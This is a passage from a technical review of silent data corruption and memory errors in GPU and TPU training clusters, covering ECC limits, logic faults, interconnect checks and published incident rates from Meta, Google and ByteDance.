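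Containment keeps wrong data out of the model, but the job is lost. Cui and colleagues describe a job on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, that had been running on an H100 node for almost 23 hours when a GPU reported a double-bit error. The job failed 11 seconds later, and the node could not accept new work for about 19 hours. In a training run, losing one program normally stops the whole run until engineers restart it from a checkpoint.

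Containment can also fail, and the error may then affect everything running on the GPU until someone resets it. NVIDIA says this is rare. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Delta study, describes an uncontained error that lasted 17 days while the system was still in testing. The error produced more than a million duplicate log entries, but no monitoring was in place to trigger a reset. It was not silent, because the hardware reported it, but a report protects a training run only if a person or a program acts on it.

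### How often accelerators report memory errors

The Delta comparison covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The H100s are part of combined processor modules called GH200s. Both groups ran a similar mix of scientific and AI work at similar temperatures.

| | A100 (40 GB HBM2e) | H100 (96 GB HBM3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 9.6 million | 2.1 million |
| Double-bit errors | 1 | 17 |
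| Repeated single-bit errors at one address | 33 | 7 |
| Total that the driver treats as uncorrectable | 34 | 24 |
| Average GPU-hours between them | 283,271 | 88,768 |
| Successful row remappings | 34 | 16 |
| Failed row remappings | 0 | 8 |
| Contained errors | 13 | 14 |
| Uncontained errors | 11 | 19 |

One H100 averages 88,768 hours, or about ten years, between uncorrectable memory errors. A cluster of 10,000 would have one every nine hours, compared with every 28 hours for the same number of A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the H100's larger memory, since the gap per gigabyte is only 24 per cent. They suspect that HBM3's lower signalling voltage and its taller stacks, which are harder to cool, also contribute.

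However, 33 of the 34 errors on the A100s were repeated single-bit errors, while most of those on the H100s were true double-bit errors. The A100s had one double-bit error in 9.6 million GPU-hours, and the H100s had one in about 125,000. These rates are uncertain, because the A100 figure depends on a single event and the H100 data come from the machine's first five months of operation, when weak parts tend to fail. Operators replaced two H100s because of memory errors. The H100s had one double-bit error in about 12 million gigabyte-hours, somewhat more than twice the rate of uncorrected errors in MareNostum's DIMMs.

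Remapping or containment left the GPU usable after 92 per cent of the uncorrectable errors on the H100s. But the H100 has only 512 spare rows, the same as the A100, for 2.4 times as much memory. Cui and colleagues attribute the eight failed remappings to the GPUs running out of spare rows.

Wu and colleagues studied a much larger population, more than 60,000 HBM2 stacks on about 15,000 accelerators in 19 data centres, between March 2021 and June 2023. They counted 466 million corrected errors and 3,334 uncorrectable errors that needed immediate action. Scrubbing found another 49,297 uncorrectable errors, though it often counts the same fault again on each pass.

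All the corrected errors came from 10,817 memory cells in only 808 stacks, or 1.3 per cent of stacks. That is an average of about 43,000 errors per cell, so most of the count comes from the same defective cells failing repeatedly. Only 229 stacks had an uncorrectable error that needed action.

Half of the faulty banks had errors in a single cell, and 29 per cent had errors concentrated in one or a few columns. Only 5 per cent had errors concentrated in rows, although row faults are the usual kind in ordinary server memory. Wu and colleagues suspect broken through-silicon vias, which can damage a whole column. A word on such a column may have several wrong bits.

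In this data, uncorrectable errors usually appeared without earlier corrected errors in the same bank, which suggests that they did not build up from independent single flips. Only 11.2 per cent of the banks had both corrected errors and uncorrectable ones that needed action. Wu and colleagues' models for predicting uncorrectable errors from earlier corrected ones performed poorly, with an average precision of 22 per cent and a recall of 15 per cent. Once a bank had one uncorrectable error, the next came within an hour in 83 per cent of cases. Scrubbing can do little against faults like these.

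On Summit, a US supercomputer with 27,648 V100 GPUs and HBM2 memory, GPUs that had had one double-bit error were similarly prone to more. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (2024) describes these errors as rare, but they always ended the job and could waste thousands of node-hours.

None of the three studies covers HBM4, so they don't show whether the newest stacks are better or worse. They also cover only accidental faults, but security researchers have shown that people can deliberately induce bit flips in memory.

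### Which memory errors could have been silent?

These studies count only uncorrectable errors that ECC reported, so none of those errors was silent. Error logs can't show how many other errors got through. A miscorrected triple error would appear as an ordinary repair among Wu and colleagues' 466 million corrected errors, and an undetected error would not appear at all. Delta's logs omit isolated single-bit errors, so a miscorrection there might leave no trace.

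Radiation tests can count silent errors because the experimenters know what they stored in the memory. The HBM2 experiment in *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* used a neutron beam, which mimics the effect of cosmic rays at a faster rate. The beam also damaged some memory cells, causing intermittent errors that cosmic rays would not normally cause, so the researchers had to filter these out. Radiation tests don't measure errors from manufacturing defects and wear, which seem to cause many of the errors in the field.

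The researchers used the remaining error patterns to design codes that need no more check bits than SECDED and would probably not slow the memory down. These codes sharply lower the risk of silent corruption and cut uncorrectable errors by a factor of up to 7.87. Much of the risk of silent corruption in HBM therefore comes from using a code that doesn't match how the memory fails, and designers can reduce that risk without adding storage.

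SECDED passes 73 of every 256 completely scrambled words as valid and reports the other 183. If all 17 double-bit errors reported on Delta's H100s were really scrambled words, which is a pessimistic assumption, a rough estimate is that about seven more got through silently, or one per 300,000 GPU-hours. At this rate, the 35 million GPU-hours of training that Lei and colleagues monitored would have contained about 110 silent memory errors, but they confirmed only 18 silent incidents of all kinds. The comparison is loose, because their monitor checked only part of the computation and their GPUs may have had different memory. Still, it suggests that most reported errors are real double-bit errors, or larger ones whose patterns the code usually catches.

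### The one-bit error at ByteDance

Lei and colleagues examined eight machines with known silent corruption in detail. In one of them, the memory itself seems to have corrupted the data, and they list the fault as an HBM error with single-bit flips.

Their monitor found it by checking calculations that training often does twice. To save memory, the program discards some activations after the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. On healthy hardware both results are identical to the last bit, so the monitor compares a short fingerprint of each. On this machine the fingerprints differed. The program had saved an intermediate FP32 number during the forward pass, and one of its bits had changed from 0 to 1 before the program read it again during the backward pass.

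The paper prints only 31 of the FP32 number's 32 bits, so it is hard to say exactly how much the number changed. The ninth printed bit flipped. If the missing bit comes before it, the flip hit the top bit of the fraction and made the number about 35 per cent larger. If the missing bit comes after it, the flip hit the lowest bit of the exponent and doubled the number.

Software often drops leading zeros when it prints binary numbers. If that happened here, the missing digit is a zero sign bit and the number went from about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ to 3.5 × 10¹⁹, which is extraordinarily large for an intermediate value in a neural network. If the last digit is missing instead, the number roughly doubled, from about −0.92 to −1.83, which is a much more typical size. The number therefore probably doubled, but the evidence is not conclusive, because Lei and colleagues traced another fault to a matrix multiplication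 whose correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰.

The lack of an ECC alert is more puzzling, because SECDED is designed to correct single-bit errors. Lei and colleagues suggest a "potential ECC failure" but do not diagnose it further, and several explanations are possible.

The bit may have flipped while ECC was not protecting it, as it moved between the processor's circuits and the memory controller. That would produce one wrong bit and no ECC report, with no fault in the HBM cells. This explanation requires only one fault, but it conflicts with the classification as an HBM error.

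The ECC circuit may have been defective. A decoder that failed to act on a non-zero syndrome would let single-bit errors through, and one that flipped a correct bit after the syndrome check would create them. This explanation fits the suggestion of an ECC failure most directly. Such a defect would probably affect many other memory words too, so writing known data and reading it back should reveal it.

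More than one stored bit may have been wrong. In Hsiao's code, most data bits belong to three check groups. If one of these data bits flips together with its three check bits, all the checks pass and the program sees a single wrong bit. Four independent flips are extremely unlikely to land in exactly those places, but a physical defect that links the four cells could flip them all. If only three of the four had flipped, the decoder would have flipped the fourth itself and counted a corrected error.

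ECC may have been off, since operators can disable it on many data-centre GPUs. That would fully explain why no error was reported, but it would be unusual for a large training cluster.

Other causes fit the evidence poorly. If the memory had returned data from the wrong address, or missed a write and kept an old value, the number would almost certainly have differed in many bits. A software bug is possible, since the monitor once flagged a training program that wrote outside its own block of memory. But such a write would normally change whole bytes, and the incidents that Lei and colleagues confirmed as silent corruption all recurred on the same GPU.

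NVIDIA's diagnostic tool reported the same memory fault twice on the GPU that passed every offline test after a restart and failed again a month later, once before the restart and once after the relapse. Lei and colleagues don't say whether this was the GPU with the one-bit error. If it was, a lasting memory defect becomes more likely than a flip on the way to or from the memory, but it would still be unclear why ECC did not repair a single wrong bit.

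## Which faults in an accelerator does memory ECC not see?

The one-bit error at ByteDance is unusual because it seems to have arisen in memory, the best-protected part of a GPU. In each training step, numbers also pass through registers, arithmetic circuits and links between chips, and memory ECC covers few of these.

### The path of a matrix multiplication

Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix of activations by a matrix of weights, both in BF16, and that each row of activations has 4,096 numbers. Each number in the output is then a sum of 4,096 products:

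c = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₄₀₉₆b₄₀₉₆

The GPU reads the a's and b's from HBM, and the memory controller checks every word as it arrives. The numbers then go into the L2 cache, fast on-chip memory that the whole GPU shares, and from there to one of the GPU's many processor blocks (NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors). Each block has its own L1 cache and a register file, a small memory that feeds the arithmetic circuits directly. SECDED protects the caches on the A100 and H100, and *SwapCodes* (Sullivan, Hari and colleagues, 2018), a study by NVIDIA researchers, reports that data-centre GPUs usually have it on the register file too. In each of these memories, the hardware can repair a single flipped bit.

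The numbers then enter the arithmetic unit, where multipliers form the products and adders add them to a running sum in FP32. Between stages, the values sit in pipeline registers, which are small storage cells in the circuit. Normally, nothing checks the arithmetic or these registers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, names arithmetic logic and pipeline registers as the sources of the silent errors that its engineers look for. The result then goes back to the register file, where an encoder gives it new check bits, and through the caches to HBM.

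| Part of the accelerator | What it does | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Stores weights, activations, gradients and optimizer state | SECDED or a similar code |
| L2 and L1 caches | Keep copies of data in use | SECDED, or parity in some units |
| Register file | Feeds the arithmetic units | SECDED |
| Pipeline registers | Hold values between stages of a calculation | Usually none |
| Multipliers, adders and accumulators | Compute the result | Usually none |
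| Control logic | Schedules work and selects addresses | No code; some faults cause an error report or a hang |
| Links to other chips | Carry activations and gradients | A check on each packet, with resending |

The error counters that operators can read also cover errors in storage but not in arithmetic. NVIDIA's monitoring tool counts errors in device memory and in on-chip memory, and sorts the on-chip errors by location: L2 cache, processor block, microcontroller, PCIe unit (the connection to the rest of the server) or other.

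Arithmetic is harder to check than memory. A stored word should come back unchanged, so check bits computed at the write still apply at the read. A multiplication produces a new number, and SECDED has no low-overhead way to compute its check bits from those of the inputs. Some codes, such as residue codes, do allow this. A residue code stores the remainder after division by a small number such as 3, and the remainder of a product can be computed from the remainders of its inputs. For example, 7 × 5 is 35. The remainders of 7 and 5 are 1 and 2, which multiply to 2, and 35 also leaves a remainder of 2. But a GPU has many kinds of instruction, and Sullivan and colleagues think a separate checker for each would add a lot of overhead and complexity. Floating-point rounding makes checking harder still.

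*Strix* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much chip area and power it takes to protect a whole accelerator. It started from an open-source design and protected each part differently. Registers use SECDED, and local memory uses checksums of whole blocks. A separate circuit checks the matrix unit's sums, and the units for non-linear functions use either mathematical identities or a majority vote among three copies. In a large configuration, this protection added 8.7 per cent to the chip's area and 16.8 per cent to its power use. The design is for running models, not training them, and it can ignore errors in the fraction bits to reduce overhead.

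### Why ECC preserves a wrong result

Write E(d) for the codeword that the encoder makes from data d. Every codeword passes all its checks, so H·E(d) = 0 whatever d is. Now suppose an adder should have produced d, but a fault has flipped the bits in the pattern e, so the encoder receives d + e. Because the checks are simple sums of bits, the stored word is

E(d + e) = E(d) + E(e)

and its syndrome is

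s = H·E(d) + H·E(e) = 0 + 0 = 0

If a bit flips on the way out of the adder, before the result is encoded, the check bits are computed from the wrong value and match it, so SECDED cannot detect the error. Sullivan and colleagues call such stored results "valid-yet-incorrect codewords". If the same bit flips in a register after encoding, the check bits still correspond to the correct value, and SECDED can repair the flip. The syndrome is non-zero for any one or two flips that occur after encoding.

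Moving the number doesn't expose the error either, because each cache or memory that receives it encodes it afresh.

Sullivan and colleagues propose a way for ECC to catch errors in a GPU's pipeline. In their design, the GPU runs each instruction twice and stores the data from the first run with the check bits from the second. If an error affects only one run, the data and check bits don't match, and the ordinary ECC decoder detects this at the next read. In simulations, the method caught more than 98.8 per cent of pipeline errors with a standard SECDED register file, and the fastest version slowed programs by 15 per cent on average. The method requires hardware changes, and the study covers only transient faults. If both runs use the same circuit, a permanent defect could corrupt them in the same way, and the decoder would miss the error because the data and check bits would match.

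Many pipeline errors do no harm. Sullivan and colleagues cite two injection studies in which programs silently produced wrong output in up to 20 and 40 per cent of cases, respectively.

### What simulated defects do to the output

The gate-level simulation by Tung and colleagues at NVIDIA, Duke University and the University of Rochester is probably the most complete public study of how permanent defects in a GPU's logic affect its results. They used a *stuck-at* fault model, in which one connection between logic gates stays permanently at 0 or 1. The simulated GPU had only two processor blocks, with ECC on its caches and memory.

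They sampled fault sites evenly across a processor block's logic and left out those that a given test program could not exercise. For one typical program, this cut 6,925 candidate sites to 1,507. Each of the 63 test programs performed one operation (addition, multiplication, a combined multiply-and-add or a matrix product) in one number format on generated test patterns. After each run, they compared the output memory bit by bit with that of a fault-free run. The work took more than three million simulator-hours.

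The roughly 25,000 silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values, or 24,000 per case on average:

| What the program found in place of the right value | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| An ordinary but wrong number | 48.31% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

These are shares of wrong values, not of faults, so a defect that zeroes a whole block of output counts for far more than one that corrupts a few sums. Even though half of the wrong values are zero, the share of defects that produce zeros may be different. A check for NaN might also catch more than 1 per cent of faults, since a defect needs to produce only one NaN among thousands of wrong values to be caught.

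Tung and colleagues give two reasons why NaN and infinity are rare. First, both values need an exponent field of all ones, which is many bit flips away from that of a typical value. Second, the circuits that handle exponents are simpler than those that handle fractions. The first reason may be weaker in training than in the simulation. A number between 1 and 2 has the exponent field 01111111, so a single flip of the top bit turns it into infinity or NaN.

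The zeros come mostly from faults in the control logic, which determines what each part of the chip does and when. A control fault can cancel an operation or send its result to the wrong address, so the output memory keeps the zeros it started with. Real training programs constantly reuse memory, so the same fault there could leave old numbers instead, which would be harder to notice. Control faults often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of a processor block's output. The hardware frequently reports these faults, but the unreported ones do the most damage.

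Faults around the L1 cache also corrupted many values at once, even though the simulated caches had ECC. ECC protects the stored bits but not the logic that finds them. If a fault makes the cache return the wrong line, for instance, the data can be a valid codeword that belongs to another address. Defects in arithmetic units usually affected fewer values, but these units take up most of the chip's area and so account for most of the possible fault sites.

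### Why bit flips fit memory better than logic

Engineers often simulate hardware errors by flipping one bit of a number, or two neighbouring bits. This is a reasonable model of memory faults, because a memory cell holds a single bit and can lose it without affecting the rest of the word. But in an arithmetic circuit, one gate can influence many bits of the result.

A single broken wire in an adder can corrupt several bits of the result. To add 7 and 1, a four-bit adder computes 0111 + 0001. The last column gives 0 and carries a 1, which passes through the other columns to produce 1000, or 8. If the wire for that first carry is stuck at 0, the adder outputs 0110, or 6, which differs from the correct result in three bits. The same adder still gets 2 + 1 right because no carry arises, so the error also depends on the inputs.

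In the simulation, single-bit flips never exceeded 40 per cent of the ordinary wrong values, whichever part of the chip had the defect, and many values had several flipped bits. Tung and colleagues compare this with reports from CPUs, where the single-bit share was 72 to 98 per cent, though those reports come from real defective processors rather than simulated ones. Flips were most common in the lowest bits of the fraction and least common in the exponent. An experiment that flips one randomly chosen bit therefore hits the exponent too often and almost never produces the zeroed blocks that control faults cause.

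The wrong values also followed a pattern. GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together, and errors tended to recur every 2, 4, 8 or 16 positions in the output, depending on the faulty unit. Lei and colleagues found a similarly regular pattern from a faulty matrix unit in a production GPU. A faulty adder takes part in thousands of calculations, while a stuck memory cell would spoil only the values stored at its address.

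The simulation's percentages are not measurements of real GPUs. It modelled stuck connections, which are wrong whenever a program uses them, while production defects often cause errors only now and then. A Siemens engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* says silent errors usually come from poor connections or weak transistors that switch slightly too late. Tung and colleagues acknowledge that such faults differ from stuck ones, but argue that most localised faults travel through the same circuits to the output and so leave similar patterns. This is plausible, but their study did not test it.

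The simulated GPU was also small, with two processor blocks where a full data-centre GPU has more than a hundred. Each test program ran a single short operation, without the later layers that could hide or spread an error in training. The researchers sampled sites evenly, so the results don't give more weight to circuits that fail more often in practice.

### Links between accelerators

Data in transit has a different kind of protection, a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender computes this short number from a whole packet and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, it rejects the packet and the sender transmits it again. Because the sender still has a good copy, the CRC doesn't have to identify the wrong bits, so it can avoid SECDED's worst failure, the false repair.

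NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs in a server, works this way and resends from the last good packet. Across all of Delta, an NVLink error was reported every 6.9 hours on average. Cui and colleagues found that 34 per cent of the jobs that encountered an error still finished, which they attribute to the resending. The other 66 per cent failed, but the failures were visible.

InfiniBand, a common network between servers, puts two CRCs on each packet. According to Safari Books Online's *Network Layer Overview*, one covers every field, including those that switches may change, and the other covers only the fields that stay the same. The second is more useful for catching silent errors because switches don't need to recompute it.

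Ethernet's own CRC can change on the way to the receiver. *Ethernet Checksums Are Not Good Enough for Storage* (2015) points out that switches which route between networks calculate a new CRC for each packet. Jones warns in *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* that if such a switch corrupts the data in its own memory, it can send the wrong data with a correct CRC. Memory ECC has the same weakness, because it can't detect data that was already wrong when the code was calculated. Many Ethernet AI clusters use a protocol called RoCE, which adds InfiniBand's unchanging CRC to the packet. When Liu asked NVIDIA how to turn that check off, in *Can I closed icrc computing?*, the company's support staff replied that the specification requires it.

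Even this check ends at the network card, which still has to write the data into memory. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part III* (2026) argues that neither the CRC nor memory ECC covers the card's buffers or that last transfer. The card may then report that the data was delivered successfully even though it is corrupted. The size of this gap depends on the hardware, since some devices check their own buffers. NVIDIA's GPUs, for example, count memory errors in their PCIe units.

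An all-reduce does arithmetic as well as communication. In the usual scheme, each accelerator adds its own gradients to those it has received and passes the sum on. The CRC protects the packets, but the circuits that do the additions have no check, so a wrong sum goes out in a packet with a correct CRC.

Lei and colleagues found no silent corruption caused by communication in 35 million GPU-hours, and they suggest that the layers of checks on the links explain this. This evidence is a little weak because their main monitor tests whether a GPU calculated correctly from its inputs, and would miss a gradient corrupted in transit. They also occasionally replayed whole training tasks, and the losses matched. Corruption on the links is therefore probably much rarer than corruption in the chips.

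### Host processors and stored checkpoints

The server's CPUs, which prepare the training text, convert it to tokens and copy checkpoints to storage, have the same weakness as accelerators. Google tells its cloud customers that ECC protects many parts of a CPU, such as its caches, but that some errors in computation still go undetected. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) notes that Google traced such errors to manufacturing defects in CPU cores, and Zheng and colleagues occasionally encountered them in training at ByteDance. If a faulty core turns one token into another, the GPUs receive a valid but incorrect token, and no check on the accelerator can detect the error.

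A checkpoint travels from HBM through the server's DIMMs and usually across a network to disks. Disks have their own codes, and storage systems often add RAID, which spreads data and parity over several drives so the data survive the loss of one. Errors still get through. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 41-month study of 1.53 million drives that recorded more than 400,000 checksum mismatches. The RAID controllers missed about 30,000 of them, which only scrubbing found.

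The same paper cites a 2007 study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, that found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted out of about 97 petabytes, or roughly 1.2 bytes per billion. A checkpoint for a model with 100 billion weights takes about 1.2 terabytes with the weights and both running averages in FP32, so CERN's rate would give about 1,400 wrong bytes per checkpoint on average. Storage errors tend to damage whole blocks, so most checkpoints would have no wrong bytes and a few would have many. The CERN figure is also nearly two decades old, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

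Engineers can compute a checksum when they save a checkpoint and verify it when they load the file, which would catch most damage in between. But if a faulty GPU produced wrong weights before the program computed the checksum, the checksum will still match them.

Loading a checkpoint can spread an error to every copy of the model. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a training system in which one copy reads the checkpoint from storage and sends the weights to the others, to avoid overloading the storage service. If an error in that read went unnoticed, every copy would start from the same wrong weights, and comparing the copies would not reveal the error.

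## How often has silent corruption been found in training clusters?

Data-centre operators found silent corruption in ordinary server processors before they found it in training clusters. *Cores that don't count* (2021) reported that some of Google's processor cores occasionally calculated wrongly although they had passed manufacturing tests. Google put the rate at a few bad cores per several thousand machines. Meta found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. One of them sometimes calculated a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files.

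Neither company published an exact count. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) quotes both estimates and adds a precise one from Alibaba's cloud. Over 32 months, Alibaba ran 633 test programs from the chip maker on more than a million processors in 28 data centres. It found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, and the chip maker confirmed the faults.

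Tests before a machine entered service caught 90 per cent of these processors. Most of them passed the first two of three checks and failed the last. Some others passed several rounds of regular testing in service before they failed, and Alibaba also traced errors to faults that the test programs never triggered. Rates ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across processor designs, and newer designs were no better. A rate measured on one generation of GPU may therefore poorly predict the rate on the next.

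Meta gives a higher figure, about one silent fault per thousand devices, and attributes it to the denser circuits of accelerators. Its figure for bit flips like those caused by cosmic rays is one per million. Meta gives no time period for either figure, so they could be shares of devices with a defect or errors over some unstated interval. The first reading seems more natural for silent faults, which Meta mostly attributes to silicon defects.

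### What Meta and Google have reported

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a language model with 405 billion weights, classifies 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) has a similar list for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The rows that matter here are these:

| Cause of interruption | Llama 3 | Job on about 32,000 GPUs |
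|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 50 (7.4%) |
| HBM | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 (4.5%) | 8 (1.2%) |
| Server main memory | 2 (0.5%) | Not available |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%), including other numerical problems |

(Meta prints 30.1 per cent beside the 148 faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35.3 per cent, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.)

Memory errors interrupted Llama 3 training about 15 times as often as silent corruption did. A memory error that stops a job is normally one that ECC has detected, so the higher count doesn't mean that memory caused more wrong numbers. If all 16,384 GPUs ran throughout, HBM caused one interruption per 295,000 GPU-hours. The H100s on the Delta supercomputer reported uncorrectable memory errors at about three times that rate, but not all of those would have stopped a job.

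The six silent cases are less certain than the rest of the table. Meta lists silent corruption among suspected hardware problems and doesn't explain how its engineers identified it. Some of the 148 GPUs classed as faulty may also have been calculating wrongly. Training appeared stable, with few loss spikes, and nobody had to intervene to correct divergence.

The 37 interruptions in the larger job are an even less precise count of silent corruption, because that row combines it with numerical problems such as NaN, which can also come from software. Engineers found some of the corruption only when they evaluated the model, and they often had to investigate such cases by hand.

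Google's best-known figure comes from *Gemini* (2023), the report on its first Gemini models, where Google described silent corruption as extremely rare but expected it to affect training "every week or two" at that scale. Zheng and colleagues and Altenbernd and colleagues both cite this expectation as a rate that Google observed. Google didn't publish the number of chips, so outsiders can't calculate a rate per chip.

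*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google trained these models on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, with a system that immediately repeated any step whose metrics looked suspicious. The system repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those repeats revealed hardware corruption. That is 0.015 per cent of all steps, or about one in 6,700.

If a step took ten seconds, to pick a number for illustration, a corrupted step would turn up about every 18 hours, far more often than every week or two. The two figures need not conflict, because the later run may have used more chips and Google had better tools for finding corruption by then. A single faulty TPU can also spoil several steps in the few minutes before the system finds and excludes it, so there were probably far fewer faulty chips than corrupted steps. On the other hand, the system never repeated a step that looked normal, so the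 0.015 per cent leaves out corruption that had no visible effect on the metrics.

### The defective GPUs at ByteDance

ByteDance has published much more about the faulty devices. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs with confirmed silent corruption from its training clusters. Thirteen were discovered because they disrupted a training job, and the other ten because they failed stress tests built from real training workloads. In one of the disruptions, a faulty remainder calculation produced token numbers outside the model's vocabulary, and the program crashed when it tried to look them up.

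The researchers recorded the kernel in which each GPU first went wrong. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU and carries out an operation such as a matrix multiplication. They published percentages, which correspond to these numbers of GPUs:

| Kernel that first gave a wrong result | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Plain matrix multiplication | 4 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks | 4 |
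| Attention, which lets each token draw on others in the text | 3 |
| Six other kernels, including normalisation, averaging and moving values to new positions | 2 each |

The table shows that the faults had no single typical location. This doesn't mean that matrix units are mostly sound, because several of the other kernels also multiply matrices.

For the four GPUs that failed in plain matrix multiplication, Zheng and colleagues repeated the operation in six number formats:

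| GPU | FP32 | FP64 | BF16 | FP16 | TF32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

FP64 is a 64-bit format that language-model training hardly uses. FP16 has a shorter exponent than BF16. TF32 is an NVIDIA format with the same exponent length as FP32 but a shorter fraction, and INT8 stores small whole numbers. The GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units handle FP32 and FP64, while separate matrix units handle the other four formats.

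None of the four GPUs failed in BF16, the format used for most matrix multiplication in training. Three failed in FP32, which training typically uses to add up gradients and update weights. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors. But size can't be the whole explanation, since two GPUs failed in INT8 and not in BF16. BF16 can also fail, as Lei and colleagues found when they traced a fault in one processor block to an instruction that multiplies BF16 matrices. The general-purpose units in the same block gave correct results for the same inputs.

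The errors also depended on the numbers being multiplied. In a separate test of three GPUs, two gave wrong FP32 results across the whole range of inputs. The third gave wrong results only within certain bands of values, and its errors were smaller than 0.001, which later calculations can easily absorb. One of the first two also got every FP64 result wrong and took 50 times as long as normal.

#### How often a defective GPU fails

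A defective GPU may fail constantly or almost never. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had triggered the alert and measured how often the GPU produced an incorrect block of numbers. Across the confirmed cases, this rate ranged from 100 per cent to 0.000001 per cent, or one replay in 100 million.

ByteDance started ten training runs from one checkpoint, and six of them had loss spikes, at different steps. The published curves cover about 300 steps each. If every step had the same chance of a spike, that chance would have been about 0.3 per cent. The rate of wrong calculations must have been higher, since many errors don't visibly move the loss.

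Finding a faulty GPU by rerunning the job takes a lot of computing if the GPU rarely fails. Zheng and colleagues estimate that at a failure rate of 1 per cent, the search uses 2.9 per cent as much computing as the whole training run. At 0.01 per cent it uses nearly three times as much as the run, and by then at least ten checkpoints may contain corrupted data. Operators will therefore mostly catch the GPUs that fail often. The GPUs in the sample that fail least often probably represent a larger group that nobody has identified.

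#### When the defects appear

Zheng and colleagues also recorded when each confirmed case first appeared:

| When ByteDance found the fault | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 25% |
| First two months of use | 25% |
| Up to six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

Alibaba, by contrast, caught 90 per cent of its faulty processors before they entered service. Zheng and colleagues attribute the late faults to ageing. In their experience, a GPU's error rate usually rises once it has started to fail, which a defect present since manufacture would not explain well.

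Another possibility is that a GPU was defective from the beginning, but the fault appeared only when a new model used the kernel and values that trigger it. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic stress tests miss more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs, so many GPUs could have entered service with a fault. Both explanations are probably true of some devices. The percentages are also shares of the faults found, not failure rates. A fleet that is mostly a year old will produce many faults at that age even if the risk never changes.

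### Could some of the corruption have come from memory?

Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as the cause because ECC protects it and the ECC error counts were unrelated to the wrong results. Neither reason is conclusive. ECC logs only the errors it detects, so a memory fault that it missed would look the same in the log as a faulty multiplier. ECC also protects memory only when it is working, and it may not have been in the case of the one-bit HBM error.

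The tests with different number formats are better evidence. A bad memory cell would corrupt data in any format, but all four GPUs failed in FP32 or FP64 and none failed in BF16. This strongly suggests that the faults were in arithmetic circuits. However, Zheng and colleagues published this test for only four GPUs, and they describe the causes of some other failures as unclear.

The two studies' figures are also compatible. If none of 23 randomly chosen defective GPUs had a memory fault, the true share of memory faults could still be as high as about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lei and colleagues found a memory fault in one of the eight machines they examined in detail, or 12.5 per cent. Neither sample was random, and both came from ByteDance, so some devices may appear in both. Faulty arithmetic probably causes most silent corruption in training, and memory a small part, perhaps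 a few per cent.

### Incidents per GPU-hour

Lei and colleagues provide the best basis for a rate because they ran a monitor in ByteDance's training jobs and recorded how many GPU-hours it covered. In 35 million GPU-hours, the monitor identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. The other 15 would have gone unnoticed without the monitor, at least at the time.

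Each incident recurred on the same GPU, at intervals from seconds to days, so transient faults must be much rarer than permanent ones, at least among errors the monitor could catch. It caught no transient faults in 35 million GPU-hours, so their rate is probably below one per 12 million GPU-hours.

The overall rate is

35,000,000 GPU-hours / 18 incidents ≈ 1.9 million GPU-hours per incident

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs accumulates 240,000 GPU-hours per day, so it would have an incident about every eight days. An operator who noticed only the visible failures would see one every 49 days.

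The same calculation for Llama 3 starts from the size of the cluster:

16,384 GPUs × 24 hours × 54 days ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours

Six interruptions work out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Meta also ran part of its pre-training on 8,192 GPUs, so the true number of GPU-hours may be smaller. If Meta had used that smaller cluster for all 54 days, the rate would be one interruption per 1.8 million GPU-hours.

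The job on about 32,000 GPUs had a published rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and 5.5 per cent of them were in the category that includes silent corruption. With eight GPUs per server, that is about one interruption in this category per 1.5 million GPU-hours.

| Source | What it counts | GPU-hours per event | Days between events on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions attributed to silent corruption | 3.5 million | 15 |
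| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | Interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical problems | 1.5 million | 6 |
| Lei and colleagues | All confirmed incidents | 1.9 million | 8 |
| Lei and colleagues | Incidents that caused a visible failure | 11.7 million | 49 |

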